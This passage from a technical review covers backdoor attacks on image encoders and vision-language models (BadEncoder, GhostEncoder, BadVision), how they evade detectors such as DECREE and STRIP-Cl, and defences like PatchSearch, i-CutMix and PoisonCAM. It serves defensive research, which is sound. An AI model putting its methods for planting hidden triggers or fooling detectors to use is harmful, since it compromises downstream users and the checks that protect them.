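| SimCLR on STL10 | 1.7 → 95.0 | 46.1 → 97.6 | 12.3 → 98.5 |
| Google, ImageNet | 5.5 → 98.9 | 32.3 → 99.9 | 10.2 → 100.0 |
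| CLIP, trained classifier | 5.4 → 99.3 | 20.8 → 100.0 | 10.0 → 99.8 |
| CLIP, zero-shot | 2.0 → 99.8 | 53.6 → 100.0 | 10.1 → 100.0 |

These percentages include triggered images that actually belong to the target category, which is one reason the clean encoders don't score zero. The clean figures for digits are especially high. For the tests with trained classifiers, Jia and colleagues attribute this to the target, the digit one, being the most common category. The zero-shot digit classifier was barely usable, with an accuracy of 11.7%.

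Accuracy on clean images usually changed by no more than one percentage point. Most of the larger changes were increases, which favour the attacker. With the SimCLR encoders, the attack improved digit classification accuracy by around ten points, perhaps because the extra training suited that noisy dataset. But zero-shot accuracy on STL10 fell from 94.6% to 92.8%.

One altered encoder can carry several backdoors. Jia and colleagues planted three in the CIFAR10 encoder, each with its own coloured square and its own downstream task. The ASR was 93.4% for traffic signs and 100% for both digits and objects. The attacker also doesn't need the original training data. Using 10,000 unlabelled food photographs, the attack on the same encoder reached an ASR of 98.2% for objects, 93.3% for traffic signs and 84.8% for digits.

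Two detectors applied to the finished classifiers failed to detect the backdoors. Neural Cleanse, a method for supervised classifiers, reconstructs a possible trigger for each category and gives the classifier an anomaly score. A score above 2 counts as a backdoor, but the three backdoored classifiers scored between 1.25 and 1.94. MNTD, which is trained on examples of clean and backdoored classifiers, did no better than guessing.

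### Stronger than poisoning, with more access

The success rates in the table are far higher than those from Saha and colleagues' kind of poisoning. Tejankar and colleagues' averages for that attack at a 0.5% poison rate ranged from 14.2% for MoCo v2 to 42.0% for BYOL, and even the Food101 attacks averaged only 62.5%. The datasets and training methods differ, but there is also a large gap when the data are the same. *GhostEncoder* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2023) used CIFAR10 for pretraining and STL10 for classification. It reports a typical ASR of about 33% for poisoning, which rose to 82% when the poison rate was increased to 5%. *BadEncoder*'s ASR on the same pair of datasets is 99.7%.

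This gap is expected, given how the two methods work. *BadEncoder* measures and reduces the distance between triggered images and the target at every training step, while a poisoner must rely on a loss designed for something else. The size of the gap depends on the poisoning attack, since Noisy Alignment did much better than the older one in Dai and colleagues' tests.

The two attackers also face different obstacles. A poisoner has to get pictures into someone else's collection and can then wait for a trusted organisation to train and distribute the encoder. Someone who alters a finished encoder has to persuade people to use the altered file. Jia and colleagues say their attack only affects users who take an encoder from an untrusted source. Downloading the encoder from its original maker would protect users from an outsider who altered it, but not from a dishonest maker.

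*BadEncoder* may also be less reliable than the original results suggest. Wang and colleagues report that the attack on the STL10 encoder succeeded 94.4% of the time for objects and 88.4% for traffic signs, somewhat below the original figures. For digits they report 23.4%, compared with 97.6% originally. A clean encoder scored 34.5% in their test, so the attack had failed. They don't explain the difference. Their *BadEncoder* figures for the CIFAR10 encoder match the original ones to the second decimal, so they were probably copied and don't count as a second confirmation.

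### Harder to see, harder to detect

The trigger in *BadEncoder* is the same white square in every image. A person can see it, and a defender can look for a pattern that has the same effect on many images. *GhostEncoder* keeps the three loss terms but replaces the square with faint noise. A separate network, built to hide messages in pictures, writes the same short text into every image. The noise that carries the text depends on the image, so the trigger differs from image to image.

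Wang and colleagues tested *BadEncoder* and *GhostEncoder* against STRIP-Cl, a defence they had designed. STRIP-Cl overlays other pictures on a suspect image and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same, as it tends to when a strong trigger is present. For the CIFAR10 encoder and STL10 classifier, it reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of *BadEncoder* from 99.7% to 15.8%, but that of *GhostEncoder* only from 96.6% to 95.3%.

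The invisible trigger worked less well on other tasks. With the same encoder, the ASR was 65.2% for traffic signs and 24.4% for digits, barely above the 21.0% for a clean encoder. Accuracy on clean traffic signs also dropped from 81.8% to 64.9%, which a user could easily notice. Wang and colleagues' claim that the attack keeps the encoder useful holds for STL10 but not for these two tasks.

Another weakness of *BadEncoder* is that the vectors of its triggered images cluster unusually tightly, because its first loss term pulls them all towards the vector of one reference image. DECREE, the detector by Feng and colleagues, looks for such a cluster. Later attacks spread the vectors out. According to *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), the 2024 attack DRUPE disperses the triggered images and blends them into the distribution of clean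 ones. In a small test with five backdoored traffic-sign classifiers, the existing detector MMBD had an accuracy of 4%, and the paper's improved version reached 60%. *DSBA* (2026) combines the same idea with triggers that adapt to each image, and adds a loss term for the statistical difference between the vectors of triggered and clean images.

The attacker can scatter the vectors of triggered images widely without making the attack much less successful, because a classifier's regions are large and each vector only has to fall somewhere in the target class's region.

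### Vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about pictures in text. An image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a language model uses these vectors and the user's question to write the answer. Developers often take a published encoder and keep its weights frozen while they train the rest of the system. LLaVA does this with a CLIP encoder, and MiniGPT-4 does it with one called EVA. A backdoor in the encoder would therefore pass unchanged into the finished system.

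*Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (Liu and Zhang, 2025) presents BadVision, an attack that aims to make a vision-language model describe any triggered picture as if it were one image chosen by the attacker, such as a cat lying on a carpet. This is harder than attacking a classifier because a classifier typically works from a vector of perhaps 512 numbers, while a vision-language model can receive more than 40,000. The attacker also can't just scatter the vectors, because the description would lose the details of the target image.

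BadVision changes both the trigger and the encoder. Liu and Zhang first look for a faint noise pattern, changing no pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range, that already moves the clean encoder's output towards its output for the target image. They then adjust the encoder's weights to bring the output the rest of the way, which takes a smaller change than training the encoder to respond to an arbitrary white square. To avoid detection, they also train it to process other noise patterns as a clean encoder would. The detector DECREE searches for a pattern that makes the encoder's output vectors for different images similar, and after this training it no longer finds one easily.

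The attack was tested on 10,000 pictures from five datasets and counted as successful when the model's caption included the main content of the target image. It succeeded 100% of the time on LLaVA and 98% to 99% of the time on MiniGPT-4. Over eight benchmarks, the trigger caused an average relative error of 77.6% in LLaVA, while scores on ordinary pictures fell by only 1.4 points. DECREE classified both altered encoders as clean. The attack also worked without further training on a larger, 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, because it uses the same encoder.

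In the same experiments, *BadEncoder* did much worse with CLIP, succeeding only 2.2% of the time and ruining LLaVA's performance on ordinary pictures. With EVA, it succeeded 99% to 100% of the time. Jia and colleagues had attacked CLIP with success rates above 99%, but their classifiers only had to pick a category. Liu and Zhang suspect that CLIP, the smaller encoder, couldn't learn the more demanding backdoor and still work normally.

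Poisoning had even less effect. Liu and Zhang tried Carlini and Terzis' attack and a later one, BadCLIP, on two CLIP encoders, and neither raised the similarity between triggered images and the target image by more than about 0.03. This isn't surprising, because the attacks were designed to link a trigger to a category, not to one specific image. These results don't rule out poisoning that makes a vision-language model name the wrong kind of object.

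An encoder's backdoor passes to a classifier only if the classifier's task includes the target category or something close to it. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey covering attacks on robots and similar systems, therefore overstates the risk to classifiers when it warns that one compromised encoder passes its backdoor to "all downstream tasks". The claim is closer to the truth for vision-language models, because they have no fixed list of categories, and BadVision's attacker can choose almost any picture for them to describe.

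*Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models with Stealthy Semantic Manipulation* (2025) questions whether such attacks are practical, because many of them assume access to the model's internals, which an outside attacker often lacks. It poisons the vision-language model's own training data instead. The objection applies when the attacker wants to harm one company that already has a trusted encoder. It is weaker when the attacker alters a public encoder and waits for others to download it, since this requires no access to the victims' systems. Even a clean encoder isn't a complete safeguard. *Under the Skin* (2026) describes how an altered picture could pass through an untouched encoder and activate a backdoor in the language model.

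None of this work documents a case outside research. The "real-world case studies" in *BadEncoder* are Jia and colleagues' own tests on copies of the Google and OpenAI encoders. Liu and Zhang also planted their backdoors themselves.

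## PatchSearch: finding poisoned images by clustering the training set

Clustering training images to find the poisoned ones predates PatchSearch. Activation clustering, a 2018 method, does this for supervised classifiers but relies on labels.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, studied attacks in which the attacker also falsifies labels. In one, the attacker adds something like a post-it note to pictures of stop signs and labels them as speed limit signs. The trained classifier puts these pictures in the same class as real speed limit signs, but it recognises the real ones by the features of a speed limit sign and the altered ones by those of a stop sign with a note on it. This difference should be visible in the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the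 classifier computes its answer.

The method takes one labelled class at a time, compresses each image's activations to ten numbers and splits the class in two with k-means. K-means returns two clusters even when the class is clean, so a second test is needed to check for poisoning. The simplest test compares the clusters' sizes. With 15% of a class poisoned, the clusters usually held about 15% and 85% of the images, while clean classes split more evenly, at worst 30% and 70%. Chen and colleagues got better results from a slower test, in which they trained a new classifier without the suspicious cluster and used it to classify the removed images. It assigned most clean images their existing label and most poisoned images the class they had been taken from.

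On handwritten digits with 10% of the data poisoned, the clustering separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels was only 58.6% accurate, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. But according to the survey *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), poisoned and clean images don't separate well when the trigger is a single pixel in CIFAR10 pictures.

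Self-supervised learning has no labelled classes to split. Even with labels, neither test would suit Saha and colleagues' attack. The poisoned Rottweiler images do show Rottweilers, so a retrained classifier would presumably label them correctly. Half of the target category usually carries the trigger, so a perfect split between poisoned and clean images would be even, which activation clustering treats as a sign of a clean class.

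### The window that decides the cluster

Tejankar and colleagues base PatchSearch on another property of the trigger, its very large influence on the representation despite its small size. A small piece of one picture behaves like a trigger if it can move many other pictures into its own cluster.

The defender first trains an encoder on the suspect data and sorts the training images into 1,000 clusters, which take the place of classes. PatchSearch then uses a method called Grad-CAM to find the part of each image that put it in its cluster.

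Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) developed *Grad-CAM* to show which part of a picture a classifier relied on. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, called feature maps. Each map responds to a certain kind of feature, such as part of an object, and each cell in it corresponds to a region of the picture. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score *y* of a class would change if a cell of map *k* changed slightly, and averages this over the map's *Z* cells to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero:

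$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{heatmap} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

The heatmap has high values where the picture contains something that raises the score. It is coarse, with 14×14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used, but computing it takes only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

The score *y* can be any quantity that has a gradient, so Grad-CAM doesn't require a classifier. PatchSearch uses the cosine similarity between the picture's vector and the centre of its cluster. The heatmap then shows which parts of the picture put it in the cluster, and PatchSearch cuts out the 60×60-pixel window with the highest values as the candidate trigger. In a poisoned picture this window should contain the coloured square, and in an ordinary one it might contain a dog's face.

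To test the candidate, PatchSearch pastes it on the 1,000 images of the flip test set and runs them through the encoder again. The picture's poison score is the number of these images that move to its own cluster. If *x* is the picture, *t* its candidate trigger, *F* the flip test set and *k*(·) the cluster of an image, then

$$\text{poison score}(x) = \#\{z \in F:\ k(z) \neq k(x)\ \text{and}\ k(z \oplus t) = k(x)\}$$

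The flip test images lie close to the centres of their clusters, which makes them hard to move to another cluster. They don't all have to be clean, so the defender needs no trusted data. In a test with the ambulance as the target, a flip test set of 10 images was far too small. Only 5% of the 20 highest-scoring training images were poisoned, compared with 60% for a set of 100 and 80% for sets of 316 and 1,000.

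Clean images can also score highly. Tejankar and colleagues scored every image in a clean ImageNet-100 using a clean BYOL encoder. The highest-scoring window was 690 in the chime category and 356 in the meerkat category. If the flip test set had its usual size, the chime window moved more than two thirds of the set's images to a different cluster.

### From a few poisoned pictures to nearly all of them

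Only about one in 200 training images is poisoned, so PatchSearch looks for the clusters that contain the poison instead of scoring every image. In each round, it scores two random images from every remaining cluster, gives each cluster the highest score found in it so far, and drops the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores. The first round scores 2,000 images and each later round scores about a quarter fewer, for a total of about 8,000 of the 127,000 training images. When no clusters are left, PatchSearch ranks all the images it has scored.

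The search can miss a poisoned cluster if the pictures it samples there happen to be clean. This may be why Tejankar and colleagues got better results by sampling more pictures per cluster. With the ambulance as the target and the default settings, 80% of the top 20 pictures were poisoned. When they sampled four pictures per cluster and dropped about half of the clusters each round, all 20 were poisoned, and the search took about the same amount of work. When they used only 100 clusters and sampled two pictures from each, none of the top 20 was poisoned at any pruning rate.

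The ranking is good at finding some poisoned images but not all of them. Even when Tejankar and colleagues scored the whole training set, they sometimes couldn't find most of the poisoned images without also picking out many clean ones. So PatchSearch uses only the top 20 images to train a second network, the poison classifier, to recognise what they contain.

The training data for this classifier come from the suspect dataset. PatchSearch pastes one of the 20 windows, resized to between 20 and 80 pixels, at a random place on a training image and labels the result as poisonous. It labels the unaltered images as clean. Some of these labels are wrong, because the unaltered images include the poisoned ones that the search didn't find. PatchSearch takes three precautions against this:

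- It leaves out the tenth of the images with the highest poison scores.
- It varies the images heavily with random crops and colour changes, so that the classifier can't simply memorise the wrong labels.
- It stops the training early, when the classifier no longer improves on a small test set made from the 20 highest-scoring and 20 lowest-scoring pictures.

PatchSearch runs five such classifiers on the whole training set, averages their predictions and deletes every picture they flag. The defender then trains a new encoder on the remaining pictures. The new encoder can have a different architecture and training method from the first.

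### What the filtering achieved

Tejankar and colleagues, who developed PatchSearch, tested it on the usual ten pairs of target and trigger. For a ViT-B trained with MoCo-v3 at a poison rate of 0.5%, 96.5% of the top 20 images were poisoned on average. The poison classifier then removed 98.8% of the poisoned images, but about half of the 1,567 images it removed were clean. Qian and colleagues later re-ran PatchSearch and got different detection figures.

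The new encoder, trained on the filtered data, had an ASR of 0.8%, compared with 34.5% for the backdoored one. Its accuracy on patched images was 64.5%, almost the same as the 64.6% of an encoder trained on clean data. Clean accuracy barely changed, at 70.2% compared with 70.6%. The defence worked for each of the ten targets. The gap between the new encoder and the clean one was largest for the laptop, with 93 false positives instead of 39, but the attack had produced 2,172 before the defence.

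At a poison rate of 1%, the ASR fell from 51.2% to 1.5%. Little of that 1.5% seems to come from the backdoor, because the same encoder had a false positive rate of 0.9% without the trigger, about twice that of a clean encoder. At a 1% poison rate, every image of the target category is poisoned, so a successful filter removes almost the entire category. The new encoder is therefore pretrained on very few images of the target, which probably explains the extra false positives.

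PatchSearch still worked when Tejankar and colleagues changed the attack. With five triggers on each poisoned image, filtering reduced the false positives from 1,997 to 42. With BYOL, Rottweiler as the target and a 100×100-pixel trigger, they fell from 2,482 to 35. On CIFAR10, the poison classifier was unnecessary because the highest-scoring tenth of the clusters contained all the poisoned images. PatchSearch also worked in the Food101 tests, where the target came from outside ImageNet-100.

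Saha and colleagues had earlier proposed a defence that trains a new encoder to imitate the backdoored one on trusted images, which are known to be free of the trigger. Because the trigger never appears, the new encoder has no chance to copy the response to it. For MoCo v2 at a 1% poison rate, with a trusted set a quarter the size of the training set, this defence reduced false positives from 1,683 to 38 but lowered clean accuracy from 50.1% to 44.6%. With a trusted set 5% the size of the training set, accuracy fell to 32.1%. Tejankar and colleagues report 50 false positives and 49.4% accuracy for PatchSearch.

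### Filtering without knowing the attack

A defender doesn't know whether the dataset is poisoned, so PatchSearch's effect on clean data also matters. When Tejankar and colleagues ran it on clean ImageNet-100, it deleted about 6,000 images, or 5% of the set. Clean accuracy fell from 70.5% to 69.2%, and patched accuracy fell from 64.6% to 63.2%.

So PatchSearch deletes several times more pictures from a clean dataset than from a poisoned one, probably because the search always returns a top 20. Without a trigger to find, these are ordinary pictures with influential details, and the poison classifier learns to flag similar ones. The algorithm doesn't determine whether there was an attack, but a person can look through the 20 pictures in a minute and would easily notice if most of them contained the same coloured square. Someone who finds nothing suspicious could keep the 6,000 pictures and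 skip the second training run.

PatchSearch took an hour and a half on four graphics processors, while training the MoCo-v3 encoder took about 16 hours. The encoder used for the search doesn't have to be fully trained, since it only needs to have learned the backdoor. With Rottweiler as the target, a BYOL encoder produced more false positives after 60 of the 200 rounds of training than at the end. With ambulance as the target, false positives didn't reach their final level until round 100, so a defender who doesn't know the target can't tell exactly when to stop training.

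The defender also doesn't know how big the trigger is. The main experiments used a 60-pixel window for a 50-pixel trigger, but a defender would need luck to choose so close a size in practice. A window that is much too small captures only a piece of the trigger, and one that is much too large covers so much of the flip test images that even harmless windows could change their cluster assignments. In both cases most pictures would get similar poison scores, whereas a few stand out when the window fits the trigger closely. Tejankar and colleagues therefore suggest trying several window sizes and choosing the one with the highest relative standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the poison scores divided by their mean. Dividing by the mean corrects for the different scales of scores that different window sizes produce.

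They tried window sizes from 10 to 200 pixels with two encoders and two targets. In all four cases, the size with the highest relative standard deviation also put the most poisoned pictures in the top 20. They used the same procedure to choose the window size in the tests with larger triggers.

### i-CutMix: training that weakens the trigger

Tejankar and colleagues also tested a defence that doesn't look for poisoned images at all. It is a way of altering pictures during training called i-CutMix, which comes from a method for improving encoders. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *i-Mix*, treat every image in a batch as a class of its own. They mix two images and train the encoder to match the mixture with both originals, in proportion to how much of each it contains. In the CutMix version, the program pastes a rectangular crop of one image on the other:

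$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M) \odot x_j$$

$$\text{loss} = \lambda\,\ell(\tilde{x}, i) + (1-\lambda)\,\ell(\tilde{x}, j)$$

The mask *M* is 1 where image *i* stays visible and 0 where the crop of image *j* covers it. λ is the share of the picture that still shows image *i*, and ℓ is the ordinary loss for matching the mixture with another view of the given image. If a crop of a goose covers 30% of a Rottweiler picture, matching the Rottweiler has a weight of 70% in the loss and matching the goose has a weight of 30%.

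For MoCo-v3 at a 0.5% poison rate, i-CutMix reduced the ASR from 34.5% to 4.9%, although the ten individual results in the supplement average 4.7%. It also raised clean accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%, so a developer would have reason to use it even without fearing an attack. The accuracy gain depends on the self-supervised method, and was about five points for MoCo v2 but only half a point for BYOL. It might also be smaller for encoders trained on huge collections, since Lee and colleagues single out small training sets as a case where their method helps.

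The table gives the average ASR in percent for each defence. The last column is for encoders trained on clean data without i-CutMix.

| Encoder, poison rate | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both | Clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3, 0.5% | 34.5 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| MoCo-v3, 1% | 51.2 | 8.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| BYOL, 0.5% | 42.0 | 7.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| MoCo v2, 0.5% | 14.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

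On its own, i-CutMix weakens the backdoor but doesn't remove it, and some targets remain fairly easy to attack. With BYOL and the gas mask as the target, i-CutMix left 932 false positives, an ASR of 19%. It also doesn't reveal which pictures were poisoned, or whether any were. It works well alongside PatchSearch because it reduces the effect of the few poisoned pictures that PatchSearch misses. But the encoder used for the search has to be trained without i-CutMix, since a weaker backdoor is harder to find.

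A simple explanation for the effect would be that the pasted crops sometimes cover the trigger, so the encoder sees it less often. Tejankar and colleagues tested this with MoCo-v3 and the Rottweiler target by pasting other things in place of the crops:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | False positives with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Without i-CutMix | 70.5 | 1,412 |
| With i-CutMix | 75.6 | 268 |
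| Crops, but matching only the original image | 71.4 | 104 |
| Black boxes instead of crops | 71.5 | 1,333 |
| Random noise instead of crops | 70.5 | 1,480 |

Black boxes and noise also hide part of the picture, but they had almost no effect on the attack, so covering the trigger can't be the main reason pasting crops works. The crops have to come from real pictures. The third row shows that in i-CutMix, pasting the crops suppresses the backdoor, while most of the gain in accuracy comes from the weighted loss.

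Tejankar and colleagues think that a pasted crop works as a distraction. Because a small region of the picture may belong to a different image, the encoder has to rely on the whole picture. To check this, they used PatchSearch to measure how influential the windows of clean pictures are. With i-CutMix, the highest score in the chime category fell from 690 to 46. The sum of every category's highest score fell by 71% for BYOL and 45% for MoCo-v3. This test involved no trigger, so i-CutMix seems to make small regions less influential in general.

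There may be a second reason, which the ablation doesn't rule out. Some of the crops come from poisoned pictures and contain the trigger, so i-CutMix also pastes the trigger on pictures of other categories. That weakens the link between the trigger and the target that the attack depends on, which black boxes or noise can't do. This explanation would also fit the third row, where the false positives were lowest and the encoder no longer has to match a pasted trigger with the Rottweiler picture it came from.

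### Attacks that PatchSearch can't find

Tejankar and colleagues state that PatchSearch works only against patches and assumes the trigger is smaller than the objects in the pictures. PatchSearch needs a window that it can cut out and paste elsewhere, which faint noise spread over the whole picture doesn't provide. In their conference slides, they justify this focus by saying that patches are more practical for an attacker than changes to the whole image.

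PatchSearch also needs an encoder on which the attack works well. With a ResNet-18 trained by MoCo v2 at a poison rate of 0.5%, only 52.5% of the top 20 pictures were poisoned, compared with 99.5% for the same network trained by BYOL. The share was no higher among the top five. About half the windows used to train the poison classifier would have shown no trigger.

Tejankar and colleagues got around this by filtering the data with a different encoder, the ViT-B trained by MoCo-v3, which is easier to backdoor. They then trained the MoCo v2 encoder on what was left. The 0.8% for MoCo v2 in the table of defences therefore comes from a search with a larger network. They knew from their own attacks which encoder would be suitable. A defender who didn't know the target would have to guess, and how easy a target is to attack varies with the training method. Searching with several encoders would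 be safer, but each needs its own training run.

A weak attack can still be harmful. When the target was the tabby cat category, the backdoored MoCo v2 model misclassified 38% of the patched images as tabby cats.

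## How cluster activation masking finds a trigger

PatchSearch depends on Grad-CAM to pick the right part of each picture. If the heatmap highlights the wrong part, the candidate trigger doesn't contain the real one, and the poisoned picture gets a low score. PoisonCAM replaces this step by blanking out pieces of a picture and checking which missing pieces change the cluster the picture is assigned to. Qian and colleagues published PoisonCAM in December 2023 and revised the paper in November 2024.

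Cluster activation masking masks pixels in the training images, not neurons, so its name is a little misleading. It leaves the backdoored encoder unchanged. Like PatchSearch, PoisonCAM removes the backdoor by filtering the training data and training a new encoder.

Qian and colleagues replaced Grad-CAM with masking because earlier research had found that Grad-CAM can miss the region that matters, and because its heatmaps on their poisoned ImageNet-100 were spread across the image, partly in places that seemed irrelevant. Grad-CAM only estimates which parts of an image matter, while masking removes a part and measures the effect.

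### Blanking out part of a picture

The defender starts with 1,000 clusters of training images and an encoder trained on the suspect data, as in PatchSearch. PoisonCAM makes 256 copies of each image it examines and sets the pixels in one randomly placed 60×60 window of each copy to zero. The encoder turns each copy into a vector, and PoisonCAM assigns the copy to whichever of the 1,000 clusters has the nearest centre.

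Suppose the picture shows a Rottweiler with the coloured square, and the encoder has put it in a cluster of pictures with that square. Most windows miss the square, so most copies stay in this cluster, called the majority cluster. If a window hides the square, the copy should move to a cluster of ordinary Rottweilers. The windows that change the cluster therefore show where the trigger is.

But few of the 256 windows hide much of the trigger. A window that extends past one edge of the picture continues at the opposite edge, so every pixel has the same chance of being covered. For a 50×50 trigger in a 224×224 picture, about 60 windows touch the trigger, 13 or 14 hide at least half of it, and on average fewer than one hides all of it. The method can work reliably only if hiding part of the trigger changes the picture's cluster, or at least moves its vector noticeably.

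### From distances to a candidate trigger

To pick up these smaller effects, PoisonCAM also measures how far each copy's vector lies from the centre of its cluster. Let *d*ⱼ be this distance for the copy with mask *j*. PoisonCAM scales the distances so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

$$\hat{d}_j = \frac{d_j - \min_k d_k}{\max_k d_k - \min_k d_k}$$

Each mask then gets an outlier score:

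$$a_j = \begin{cases} \hat{d}_j & \text{if the copy is in the majority cluster} \\ 1 & \text{if it is in another cluster} \end{cases}$$

A mask that changes which cluster the picture is assigned to gets the highest possible score. Any other mask scores higher the further it moves the picture from the centre of the majority cluster, which Qian and colleagues take as a sign that the mask hides more of the trigger.

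The scores belong to whole masks, so PoisonCAM still has to work out which pixels matter. Let *m*ⱼ be 1 for the pixels that mask *j* covers and 0 for all others. The attention map *A* gives each pixel the average score of the masks that cover it:

$$A = \frac{\sum_j m_j\, a_j}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Here is an invented example with four masks, of which only the last changes the cluster:

| Mask | Distance to centre | Cluster changed? | Outlier score |
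|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | No | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.60 | No | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.80 | Yes | 1 |

A pixel that only mask 4 covers gets an attention value of 1. A pixel under masks 2 and 4 gets (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625, and one under masks 1 and 3 gets (0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25. The trigger is most likely in the area that only mask 4 covers.

With 256 masks, the attention map should peak over the trigger. Any 60-pixel window that covers the middle of a 50-pixel trigger also covers at least a quarter of the trigger, so pixels in the middle get high scores. Further out, more of the masks miss the trigger, which lowers the average. PoisonCAM sums the attention values in every 60×60 window and takes the window with the largest sum as the candidate trigger.

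A copy that has changed cluster always scores 1, but its distance still affects how the other scores are scaled. If mask 4's distance in the example were 0.45 instead of 0.80, mask 3's 0.60 would be the largest distance, and mask 3 would also score 1 even though it didn't change the cluster. So a score of 1 doesn't always mean that the cluster changed.

### Why clean pictures need a second test

Clean pictures also get candidate triggers. One of the 256 copies always lies furthest from its cluster's centre, and the scaling gives it a score of 1 even if the differences are tiny. PoisonCAM would stretch distances of 0.500 to 0.504, for example, to fill the range from 0 to 1. Blanking out a dog's face could also move a clean picture to another cluster. The attention map therefore shows which part of a picture matters most to its cluster assignment, whether or not that part is a trigger.

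To find out, PoisonCAM pastes the candidate on the flip test set, as PatchSearch does. A dog's face should move few of these pictures, and a trigger should move many. PatchSearch counts only the pictures that move to the candidate's own cluster, while PoisonCAM counts every picture that changes cluster:

$$\text{poison score}(x) = \#\{z \in F:\ k(z \oplus t) \neq k(z)\}$$

The symbols have the same meaning as in PatchSearch's formula.

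Counting every change helps if the poisoned pictures are spread over several clusters. They probably are, since 650 poisoned pictures would fill about five clusters of average size. Suppose a trigger moves 500 flip-test pictures to one of these clusters and 400 to another. PatchSearch would give a poisoned picture from the second cluster a score of 400, and PoisonCAM would give it 900. But harmless windows score higher too. A pasted window covers about 7% of a picture, and if it hides the main object, the picture may move to an unrelated cluster. PoisonCAM counts that move, but PatchSearch usually doesn't.

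The two methods also rank clusters differently during the search. PatchSearch uses the highest poison score in each cluster, while PoisonCAM uses the sum of the scores. If two pictures in a clean cluster score 690 and 10, and two in a poisoned cluster score 600 each, PatchSearch ranks the clean cluster first (690 against 600), while PoisonCAM ranks the poisoned one first (1,200 against 700). Summing reduces the influence of a single odd picture, but it may also lower the rank of a cluster with one poisoned picture and one clean one. Comparing the two complete defences tests the masking and both of these changes together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

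The paste test still makes mistakes. Some of the errors that Qian and colleagues examined were clean pictures with patterns like honeycomb, which affected the encoder so strongly that they acted as natural triggers. Others were pictures in which some pixels happened to resemble the real trigger. Masking can't prevent these errors, because it correctly finds the most influential part of the picture.

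### Solid masks, and how many

Qian and colleagues varied the method's settings on ImageNet-100, with Rottweiler as the target and a 0.5% poison rate. They used two measures of how well a candidate window matches the real trigger. Intersection over union is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover together. The catch rate is the fraction of the real trigger that lies inside the window.

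The paper first compared three kinds of mask, which blank out the whole window, small blocks in a chequered pattern, or a random half of the blocks. The solid mask did best on both measures, although the partial masks could break up the trigger while leaving more of the subject, such as a dog, visible. The solid mask's windows contained almost the entire trigger, from the 20 highest-ranked windows to the top 100, and the poison classifier trained on them had the highest precision and a recall of nearly 100%.

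The trigger's design may explain why. Enlarging the original 4×4 image turns each of its pixels into a soft blob about 12 pixels wide. A fine chequered pattern leaves part of every blob visible, which may be enough for the encoder to recognise the trigger. A trigger with fine detail might give a different result.

Using more masks improved both measures and the poison classifier until the results levelled off. Using 16 masks would leave nearly a third of the pixels uncovered and without an attention value, while 256 masks cover each pixel about 18 times on average. Qian and colleagues chose 256 as a compromise between accuracy and time.

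Another experiment varied the window's width from 40 to 80 pixels. Larger windows sharply reduced intersection over union, partly because they include more area outside the 50-pixel trigger. Even if the window contains the whole trigger, the measure can't exceed 0.69 at 60 pixels or 0.39 at 80. As the window grew, the catch rate and the classifier's precision rose at first and then fell, while its recall hardly changed. A 40-pixel window can cover at most 64% of the trigger's area. The chosen size, 60 pixels, leaves some room for placement error.

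Finally, they varied the number of clusters from 100 to 2,000. With more clusters, more of the highest-ranked pictures were poisoned, until the results levelled off. This could be because smaller clusters separate poisoned pictures from clean ones better. But the search samples a fixed number of pictures from each cluster, so it also examines more pictures when there are more clusters. The number of pictures examined seems to matter a great deal. In Tejankar and colleagues' tests of PatchSearch with 100 clusters and the ambulance as the target, sampling ten pictures from each cluster instead of two raised the number of poisoned pictures in the top 20 from 0 to 20.

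Qian and colleagues tested all of PoisonCAM's settings on a single target, Rottweiler. It was an easy target, since its attack was the most successful of their ten at this poison rate, with an ASR of 63.9%, compared with 9.3% for the pickup truck. If a trigger affects the encoder less, hiding it with a mask should also affect the cluster less, so the best number of masks could be higher for such targets. The complete defence still worked on the pickup truck with the same settings.

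### What the masks cost

Masking needs 256 forward passes per image, far more than Grad-CAM. PoisonCAM uses the same kind of search as PatchSearch and examines about 8,000 images, for a total of about 2 million forward passes.

Masking still takes fewer forward passes than the paste test, which both methods share. Pasting each of 8,000 candidates on 1,000 flip-test pictures takes 8 million forward passes, so masking adds about a quarter to the search's computation. If PoisonCAM's passes take as long as PatchSearch's, the masks would add less than half an hour to PatchSearch's hour and a half.

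Masking also takes little compute compared with training. In Tejankar and colleagues' set-up, MoCo-v3 goes through the 127,000 training images 200 times and uses two views of each image every time, or about 51 million views in total. Each view also requires a backward pass, which masking doesn't.

A defender could offset the extra computation by using a smaller flip test set, such as the 316 pictures that were enough for PatchSearch. The paste test would then take about 2.5 million passes, and the whole search, including the masks, would take fewer passes than PatchSearch does with its default settings. But PoisonCAM counts changes differently, so the smaller set might not work as well for it.

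The amount of computation depends more on the search than on the masks. Without the search, a defender would have to examine all 127,000 training images, which would take about 33 million passes for the masks and 127 million for the paste test.

### Does hiding the trigger change the cluster?

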